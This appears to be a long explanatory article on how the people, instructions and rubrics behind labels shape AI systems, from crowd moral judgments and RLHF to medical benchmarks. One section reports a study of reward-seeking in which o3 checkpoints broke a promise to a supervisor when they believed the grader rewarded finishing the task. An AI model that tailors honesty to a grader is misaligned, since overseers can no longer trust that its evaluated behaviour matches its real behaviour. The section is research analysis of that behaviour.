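Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs, and the owner wants software to check photographs of tenants' pets. The owner could train it by asking people whether each dog is large. Their answers are descriptive labels, which record whether a feature is present. The software then treats any large dog as a violation. Alternatively, the owner could show people the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it. Their answers are then normative labels, which record whether somebody broke a rule or did something wrong. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

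The researchers invented four codes, each with three forbidden features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each code.

| Setting | What breaks the code | Extra violations with descriptive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | Much bare skin, short shorts or skirt, text or pictures on clothes | Under 8 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits, threats, obscene language | Under 8 points |
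| School meals | Much sugar, much fried food, too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large, badly groomed, aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |

Twenty Mechanical Turk workers answered each version of the question for each item, which gave 40,000 judgments per version in every setting. In the descriptive version, workers did not see the code and ticked which of the three features were present. If a worker ticked any of them, the researchers counted that as a violation. In the normative version, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. No worker did both versions for the same setting.

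The last column of the table gives the average difference in the percentage of workers whose answers implied a violation. In all four settings, workers' answers implied more violations when they thought they were only describing something. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. Among meals on which the descriptive raters had disagreed noticeably, it was significant for 63%.

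Counting any tick as a violation could produce part of this gap. If a worker wrongly ticks each of three absent features 10% of the time, 27% of harmless items become violations. But it cannot explain the whole gap, because workers in the normative version also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

Another possible reason is that the code gave workers useful context, since wearing a revealing top to a party is different from wearing one to the office. Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third version, in which workers learned the setting but still only described features. Their answers still differed from the normative ones. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference. Asking about compliance instead of violation, or about the features before the verdict, did not explain the gap either.

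The researchers suggest that the two questions make people weigh mistakes differently. Wrongly calling a dog large describes it badly, but wrongly saying that it breaks the rules may harm its owner. The wording of the question would therefore change the cost ratio. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If both mistakes seem equally bad, the threshold for saying yes is 50%, so the worker says yes. If a false accusation seems three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 75% and the same worker says no. The experiment did not measure how bad workers thought each mistake was, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that close calls usually went in favour of the person or pet.

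The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained some models on descriptive labels and others on normative ones, then tested both on new items with normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while switching to normative labels improved the smaller model's accuracy by 5.5%, though results in this setting varied considerably between training runs.

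A model trained on normative labels has an advantage when the test also treats normative labels as correct. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that such software is supposed to reproduce people's judgments about violations, but they leave open whether people should establish the facts first or reach a verdict first. A building owner who wants to exclude every large dog might prefer the stricter labels, or replace "large" with a weight limit. A tenant would probably prefer the judgment of somebody who knows how the answer will be used.

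The gap may also be larger or smaller elsewhere. The codes were fictional, nobody faced a penalty, the workers all came from one website, and the researchers had selected items that arguably showed at least one forbidden feature. Still, companies that moderate comments or supervise online exams face the same choice about which question to ask. Balagopalan and colleagues found a few systems that had used descriptive labels to enforce rules. They strongly suspect that this is standard practice, but developers publish too little about their labels to prove it.

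The person who writes the question therefore adds their own judgment to the crowd's. They decide which features count, whether raters learn what their answers are for, and how many votes are needed to establish a violation. Some do this deliberately, like the specialist in Freeman and colleagues' interviews who recommended asking whether a condition could be ruled out. But a developer who asks an apparently neutral question, such as "Is this dog large?", may never notice that the wording makes the software stricter.

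### Moral judgments by the million

Delphi is a language model built to predict whether people would approve of an action. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in October 2021 with a website where anyone could try it. It outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child".

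Delphi is a good test of how far crowd labels can go, because its makers wanted it to learn morality from examples instead of rules. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues argue that AI struggles to apply abstract rules when they conflict, as "do not lie" and "do not hurt your loved ones" do over a white lie. They also say that learning from many people's views lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments", though they accept that they could not remove that role completely.

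The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments from five older datasets. The project's preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), describes these datasets in detail.

| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | What the crowd workers did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations |
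| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Wrote a moral and an immoral action to go with a rule |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Chose the less ethical of two actions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Marked social media posts as offensive or not |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Judged short scenarios chosen to avoid divisive issues |

Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Others came from the advice column "Dear Abby" and a collection of short stories.

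Many of the 1.7 million examples were generated with templates from a smaller number of crowd answers. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, which the Delphi team turned into almost five times as many examples. A worker might have written that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, and a program then produced the opposite statement, that it is rude, and labelled it as one to reject. Other templates rephrased an action as a question or added the background situation. Each action in Moral Stories could appear in six forms, so its 144,000 examples probably represent about 24,000 actions. These variations help a model handle different wording, but they don't add anyone's opinion.

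The workers had also answered different questions. Workers on Moral Stories were told to invent an immoral action, so the label "bad" reflects the assignment as well as a judgment. For the social media posts, workers said whether a post was offensive, and the Delphi team converted this into a moral verdict on posting it. As the experiment on rules shows, people might have answered differently if they had been asked for that verdict.

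On examples kept out of training, Delphi's outputs matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time. Without any sample answers, GPT-3 matched them 60.2% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%. These older general-purpose models had not trained on the Norm Bank, and GPT-3 reached 82.8% after seeing 30 samples, so part of the gap reflects Delphi's training on this particular kind of label. In all of these comparisons, "correct" means that Mechanical Turk workers agreed. The score is evidence that a model can learn a crowd's moral opinions and apply them to new situations, but it cannot show whether those opinions are right.

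The 2025 paper describes the judgments used to train Delphi as coming mainly from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US". It does not endorse them, and it warns that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. It also reports failures, such as Delphi's output of "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where many people find this offensive.

The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which produced about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. The failure rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or social class, at about 6%. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead of "have the right", perhaps because "poor people have the right" can also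 be a claim about how the world treats poor people now.

Every remedy in the paper brings in a judgment from outside the original crowd. The team selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about race and gender, and paid workers to correct the answers. Retraining on the corrected answers reduced failures from 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version, the team added ten moral rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally extreme questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The researchers say they don't endorse Gert's rules by choosing them and that other rules could replace them. But someone still has to choose the rules, and the decision that everyone should have every right in the Universal Declaration also didn't come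 from counting votes.

### Weighing an ox and judging an act

Within a month of Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues published a first critical response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which they developed into *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Their best-known example is a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the truth, which was possible because the ox had a weight that anybody could check and the guesses were scattered around it. The critics argue that a moral question has no such answer, so averaging opinions about it is a category error.

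Talat and colleagues point out that a model trained on majority opinion in the 19th century might have approved of slavery, and one trained in parts of Europe today could learn to approve of discrimination against Roma. People came to reject slavery because a minority argued against the prevailing view, but nobody can argue back against a model that outputs an average. They call this "populism without democracy". They add that nobody is accountable for the verdicts, because the workers don't know how a model recombines their answers and a machine cannot take responsibility.

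Part of this argument holds even if moral questions have right answers. Raters who grow up with the same prejudice make the same mistakes, as A, B and C did with skin folds, so a larger crowd only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A radiologist can expose the mistake about skin folds with a CT scan, but there is no comparable test for a moral mistake, so whoever corrects one must rely on arguments that other people may reject.

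The critics also dispute the word "descriptive". Delphi's makers use it to mean that the system records what people think without prescribing what is right. Each label in the Norm Bank is normative, because it expresses a judgment that an act is wrong, but the whole collection is descriptive in the way a survey is, because it records how certain people judged certain acts. Talat and colleagues accept that such data could help researchers study moral opinions, but they argue that software that answers "it's wrong" to a user's question is making a moral judgment, whatever its makers intended. A descriptive answer would have to mention the workers, as in "Most of the workers we asked would call this wrong."

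Some of the critics' objections concern the data. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral verdict. A sentence can also leave out circumstances that would change a reader's mind. Better data could reduce these faults but would not satisfy the critics, who consider moral prediction "unsafe at any accuracy". They compare AI to a car, which can have seat belts without any sense of right and wrong.

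Delphi's makers responded by changing the website soon after its release to say that Delphi was a research demonstration, and by updating the software to block racist and sexist outputs. They also narrowed their description of the system. The preprint's abstract describes a framework trained to "reason about descriptive ethical judgments", while the 2025 abstract describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants. The new wording answers the complaint about the word "descriptive", but the outputs still take the form of verdicts.

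In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues respond to the idea that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless. They cite research from law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and conclude that it may be possible to teach AI what nearly everyone agrees on. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a crowd's views are too contradictory to learn from, but a weaker answer to the example of slavery, because people can agree widely and still be wrong. Their proposal to add principles to the crowd's judgments is a better answer, but it gives up the hope that the crowd alone could supply the morality.

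The two sides later came closer. In December 2023 Liwei Jiang and Zeerak Talat gave a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*. Jiang used a simple example to argue against averaging people's judgments. If one person condemns a lie that protects a friend's feelings and another approves of it, their average judgment is neutral. So is the average for two people who don't care whether somebody wears a blue shirt. A model trained on the averages would treat moral conflict and indifference alike.

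### Who is in the crowd

Labels can also reflect who is in the crowd. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi adapted versions of questionnaires that psychologists use to study moral values. Delphi's answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but opposed harming one person for a greater good. In surveys of Americans, this pattern is more common among young, liberal and highly educated people, and Mechanical Turk workers tend to be all three.

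The match suggests, but does not prove, that the workers' backgrounds caused it. Nobody had recorded the politics of the workers behind Delphi's data, so Fraser and colleagues relied on general surveys of the website's users. The answers were also inconsistent. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, which harms one person for a greater good.

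In the joint talk, Jiang reported a study in which 613 people described their backgrounds and said whether they agreed with values that a language model had listed for or against various actions. Most people agreed with most of the values, and overall agreement did not differ significantly between groups. Checking only average agreement would have missed differences on particular items. Liberals were 78% more likely than conservatives to agree that efficiency was a reason to give rich people's land to the poor, since the new owners might use it better. Conservatives were 63% more likely to agree that giving people things for free might undermine personal responsibility.

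Labels for offensive speech are especially prone to this problem, because the people a remark targets may be a small part of the crowd. A joke might be about a minority that makes up 10% of the raters. If 90% of that minority and 30% of the other raters find it offensive, 36% of all raters do, so a majority vote labels it "not offensive". If that group made up 90% of the raters instead, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the label would be "offensive".

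The Dawid-Skene method could make this worse, because it would treat the minority's frequent disagreement with the majority as a sign of unreliability and give their votes less weight. The method assumes that each item has one true answer. That is reasonable for a collapsed lung, but for the joke, the disagreement may be what a forum's moderators need to know.

Recording that 36% of raters found the joke offensive preserves some of this information, but it doesn't show who objected. A developer who also records raters' backgrounds can report that 90% of the joke's targets found it offensive. The forum must still decide whether their reaction should count for more than everyone else's, and adding raters would only make the two percentages more precise.

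## Ratings and rubrics that train language models

Unlike Delphi, which learned from verdicts on single acts, a chatbot learns from ratings of whole answers. Its raters' judgments also reach far more people. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

### From preferences to a chatbot

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This teaches it to continue a text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. They started from a pretrained model, GPT-3, and took three steps:

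1. Paid contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the chatbot to raise its scores. No person rated these answers.

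The reward model learns much as an X-ray model does. If it gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), its predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If 73% of raters prefer A, the penalty is smallest when A's score is higher than the other answer's by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The scores therefore reflect how many raters prefer an answer, but not how strongly. If 73% of raters find a joke slightly funnier than the alternative and 27% find it deeply insulting, the joke gets the higher score.

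The third step can turn a majority into near unanimity. To stop the chatbot from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the chatbot can do is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β).

If β is 0.25 and the chatbot was initially equally likely to give either answer, the odds become about 53 to one in favor of the answer that 73% of raters preferred. The chatbot then gives that answer about 98% of the time.

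### The raters behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance website Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Most of them spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Candidates took a screening test, and OpenAI favoured people who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, who wrote good answers to delicate prompts, and who felt able to recognize sensitive speech about various groups. The researchers' judgment therefore influenced the labels through the selection of contractors.

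The 40 contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who had not taken the screening test or supplied training data. Its members agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The model had learned more than the first group's quirks, although both groups came from the same two companies. Most comparisons in the training data had only one rater, to save money, so the data do not record where other contractors would have disagreed.

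The training labels also reflected the instructions contractors received. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model listed many unpredictable factors, although the pumpkin would probably explode.

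Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the contractors, the researchers themselves (who wrote the instructions), and the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used. Those customers came mostly from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, so they did not represent everyone the model would affect. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought no single system could match everyone's preferences at once.

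### Physicians as authors of rubrics

OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes a test of language models that OpenAI later built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric, which is a list of scored criteria that a good answer should meet or avoid, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total.

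A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers instead of the physicians. It marks which criteria each answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so the rubric's author decides how much each part of an answer matters. In the invented example below, a user reports chest pain, and two physicians agree on the criteria but not on the points.

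| Criterion | First physician's points | Second physician's points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains possible causes | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |

Answer A scores 67% and answer B scores 33% under the first physician's points. The second physician's points reverse the scores, although the two physicians agree about the medicine and about what the answers contain. The points play the same role as the relative weight given to missed cases and false alarms in diagnosing pneumonia.

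Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite a figure from HealthBench's developers of 55% to 75% agreement, both between physicians and between physicians and the grading model. They also analysed 60,896 votes by 186 physicians on whether answers met any of 34 widely used criteria. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had only two votes. This is better than chance, but not by much, since 77% of the votes were "met" and two physicians voting that way at random would disagree about 35% of the time.

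The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in votes, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict physicians. The criterion being applied explained 15.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of conversation, answer, criterion and physician, or from chance. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much was chance because no physician had graded the same case twice.

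Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation was ambiguously worded or left out facts that a doctor would want. They split on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. A doctor who is not told a patient's age has to assume one, and two doctors may assume different ages. However, these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written conversations would not remove most of it.

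Rubrics now strongly influence how companies assess their models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report HealthBench results for their models. Developers also use rubrics as training signals, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). The rubric's points then serve as the reward, and the rubric's author takes over part of the role that contractors had in training InstructGPT.

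Several successors appeared in 2026. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It also released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's model outscored human physicians on it. A model can do this even though physicians wrote the criteria, because knowing what a good answer should contain is easier than including all of it every time. Automated grading can also give longer answers an advantage, so *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a length-adjusted version of the score.

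### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Experts can disagree widely when they apply broad criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress. They used eight five-point scales, such as empathy and potential harm, with a written description of each point. Although they had practised together for 90 minutes, their agreement on the eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about responses concerning hallucinations and suicide, and least about those concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

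In interviews, each psychiatrist described a good response differently. The first mainly considered whether a response could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not seek help again. The third put more weight on users' cultures and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to.

The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply about whether responses were clear enough about a chatbot's limits. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of responses a 2. The first required only that a response suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. Of the 170 responses that the first psychiatrist rated 4 on this scale, the third rated 163 a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which is neither psychiatrist's opinion.

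Some of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness, which would matter less if the psychiatrists compared pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, but comparisons would not remove the differences in what they look for. The study had only three raters, so it cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but it does show that raters with training and a shared rubric can still apply different standards.

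Psychiatrists could agree much more on a narrower criterion. All three would probably give the same answer to "Does the response state that it comes from an AI?" But whoever writes a rubric that awards points for this statement has already sided with the third psychiatrist.

Clinicians can agree well in this field. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested a rubric for how chatbots handle conversations that may involve a risk of suicide. When the researchers counted an AI judge as another rater, reliability was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. But as with the pathologists' diagnoses, close agreement does not show that the standard is right.

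### When a model supplies the labels

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly have language models produce them instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A model then uses one of the principles to choose between two answers, and its choice replaces a contractor's preference.

A short principle leaves much undecided. Suppose the principle is to choose the answer that would better support a person in distress. The three psychiatrists could all accept it and still choose different answers. A model that applies the principle also has to interpret it, and its interpretation depends on its earlier training, including the pretraining text, the ratings that shaped its later behaviour, and the developers' choices of both.

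Models can also write the rubrics. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model receives a clinical question, data from the patient's record and a reference answer, and writes three to six criteria for grading other models. Experts still seem to write better criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made AI judges about 27% more accurate. It also describes evidence that scores are too high when the same model writes and applies the rubric.

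Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, so the result depends on who those people are. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for how a chatbot should respond to someone with symptoms of psychosis. Non-expert raters then applied the criteria, and the researchers tested AI judges against those raters' consensus. The AI judges' accuracy therefore measures how closely they agreed with non-experts applying the criteria, not with the specialists themselves.

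In one large medical evaluation, a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43). Borgohain and Mariathas think this probably reflects the judges' consistency rather than better judgment.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether consistent judges also detect what they are supposed to assess. They asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the claim itself, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits changed the claim. When the judges were set to be at least 90% stable under style changes, they kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed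 it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have made a difference. They detected increases in a claim's scope better than increases in its certainty.

A judge can agree with human votes fairly often without assessing what an answer says. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs could match 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbots, using only the surface form of the two answers. This does not prove that the voters ignored content, because better answers may also tend to look different.

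### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it already has tendencies before it is trained on human ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much these tendencies persist after that training. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

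In earlier work with this question, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The new study found a similar pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 questions. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The original Gemma and Llama models already differed in this way before any preference training.

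Human ratings can reduce the difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. The difference was largest at the start of training and then shrank, but it remained after about 77,000 comparisons. In another set of experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference, and that many were not enough when they used a third base model, Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

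One-word answers reveal only part of how a reward model will score a long conversation, and the experiments on the amount of data covered only two kinds of value. The study also does not identify which texts caused the difference. Still, it shows that pretraining has already influenced a model's values before raters' labels are used to train it. In the formula for training a chatbot, pretraining affects the old odds directly and can also affect the rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B). A developer who hires the same raters and gives them the same instructions can therefore get different values by choosing a different base model.

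### Adopting a judgment or pleasing the grader

A model may learn a grader's judgment from its rewards, but it may also learn to seek the rewards themselves. Suppose a rubric gives points for telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. Training could produce a model that gives this advice because the user has chest pain, or one that gives whatever advice it expects the grader to reward. Both models give the same answers as long as the grader rewards the right advice.

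*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for it by changing what a model had learned about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

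The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

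The later version appears very honest in the last column and very dishonest in the column before it. The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership and the grader opposite preferences, so a model that followed the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader instead of users or developers also rose on average during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and developers.

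These versions came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. But results from a second model support the idea that rewards can teach this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests for reward. Changing the documents shifted its behaviour toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

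Better raters and rubrics cannot rule out reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what a good grader wants will earn the same rewards as one that has adopted the grader's standard. Ordinary tests have the same limitation because they are also graded. A model could meet every criterion that 262 physicians wrote and still give a patient different advice when nothing suggests it is being graded.

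## How to find out whose judgment a label set carries

Ouyang and colleagues reported where InstructGPT's raters came from, how OpenAI chose them and what it told them to reward. Outsiders can seldom learn this much about a set of labels. A hospital considering a model may have only a short published description of its data. Some outsiders can also get the labels or the model's scores, which allow further checks.

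### Reading the documentation

The easiest check is to read what a dataset's makers wrote about it. In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted a general questionnaire for dataset makers to health data. They interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, lawyers and engineers, about choosing and using datasets. Subjective labelling was among the most common concerns. One expert said the origin of the labels is often the hardest thing to understand, and gave chest X-rays as an example. Another asked whether a dataset defines a heart attack by blood tests or by symptoms, and warned that such choices can exclude women and ethnic minorities. Interviewees also wanted to know whether labelling guidelines were available, and what had changed between versions of a dataset and why.

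Some of the judgments behind a label are much older than the dataset. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, the most common score for disability in multiple sclerosis was originally for men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War. A dataset could include the name of the doctor who scored each patient and still omit the score's origin.

Hundreds of papers had cited the general version of the questionnaire, but very few researchers had completed one for their own data. One interviewee said that people get too little credit for creating datasets at all.

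*VIDS* makes part of this record compulsory. Each annotation comes with a file that has fields for the annotator's identity, credentials, specialty and institution, the tool and method, the date and the time spent. It also has fields for the reviewer, the review's outcome and a confidence score. A program checks the files but requires only a name or code for the annotator and either a date or a tool. The developers deliberately set this minimum low. A badly documented dataset can pass, but a buyer who opens the files will see what is missing.

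Their demonstration dataset, made from 100 public lung scans, passed all 21 checks with the annotator listed as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". Its confidence scores measure how closely the radiologists' outlines of a nodule overlapped, which a user could mistake for evidence that the outlines are right. No field records the instructions the radiologists followed or who decided that they should mark nodules.

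Labelling instructions are often missing. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) checked two years of competitions registered with the largest scientific society for medical image computing. They found no labelling instructions reported for 76% of them, although the society asks for them in its own guideline. The researchers also surveyed professional annotators at five companies and kept 298 responses. The annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor images (45%).

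Rädsch and colleagues then tested how much instructions matter. They had 156 professionals and 708 Mechanical Turk workers mark instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Workers received a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, in which an annotation missed its object completely, by a median of 34% across the five groups of workers. Most of the improvement came on difficult images.

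An outsider should therefore ask for the example pictures as well as the written rules, because annotators may have relied on the pictures to decide the hard cases. Because the experiment treated an existing set of annotations as correct, it can show how well instructions pass on a standard but not whether the standard is good.

### Keeping every rater's answer

A dataset's documentation describes how people produced the labels, and their individual answers show whether they agreed, but many datasets keep only the final label. In the *VIDS* demonstration, up to four radiologists had marked each nodule, and the developers kept a nodule only if at least two had marked it. Eleven of the 100 scans have no labelled nodules because none met this condition. If only one radiologist marked a nodule, the final labels don't show whether that radiologist was mistaken or the others missed it.

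Soft labels preserve some of the disagreement among raters, and developers can train on them without changing the training method. If three of five raters say yes, the label is 60% yes, and the penalty is the average of the penalties for the five separate answers.

Soft labels still don't show who disagreed with whom. If four readers each look at the same ten borderline X-rays and every image gets two "yes" votes, the soft labels are identical whether the same two readers voted "yes" each time or the pair changed from image to image.

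| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Reader D | Soft label for every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes in the first dataset | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| "Yes" votes in the second dataset | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

In the first dataset, A and B seem to apply a different rule from C and D, and the dataset's makers could ask each pair what rule it uses. In the second, all four readers say yes equally often but disagree about which images should get a yes. Only a record of each reader's answers can distinguish the two cases. Having readers label some images twice would also show how often they disagree with themselves, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure for the physicians behind HealthBench.

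The main cost is paying for more readings. Labelling 100,000 images five times takes 500,000 readings. Small panels also give only rough estimates. If 80% of all radiologists would say yes to an image, three chosen at random will all say yes about half the time, and the soft label will then be 100% instead of 80%.

A team that can pay for 30,000 readings could label 30,000 images once or 10,000 images three times. Labeling each image once lets the model train on more patients, and if the team assigns readers at random, the model can still learn how often readers say yes to similar images. But the team can't measure how often two readers disagree about the same image. As a compromise, it could collect several readings for each image in a random sample and one for each of the rest.

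Individual answers also expose each rater's mistakes. Replacing names with codes such as "reader 7" protects the raters and keeps each one's pattern of mistakes visible. But even a complete record cannot reveal an error that every rater makes.

### Comparing the labels with others

To look for a shared error, an outsider needs a second label from a different source. One method is to train the same kind of model on each label and see which people change rank, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health spending and chronic conditions. For chest X-rays, a researcher could train one network on labels from reports and another on a panel's readings. If the patients who rank higher for enlarged hearts under the panel's labels are mostly in intensive care, the report labels probably reflect radiologists' habit of not mentioning the heart in those patients' reports.

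Someone who has only a finished model's scores can compare them with several outcomes. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, did this for a simple admissions model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median.

| Outcome | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.238 |
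| Overall law school grades | 0.65 | 0.232 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.248 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 | 0.246 |
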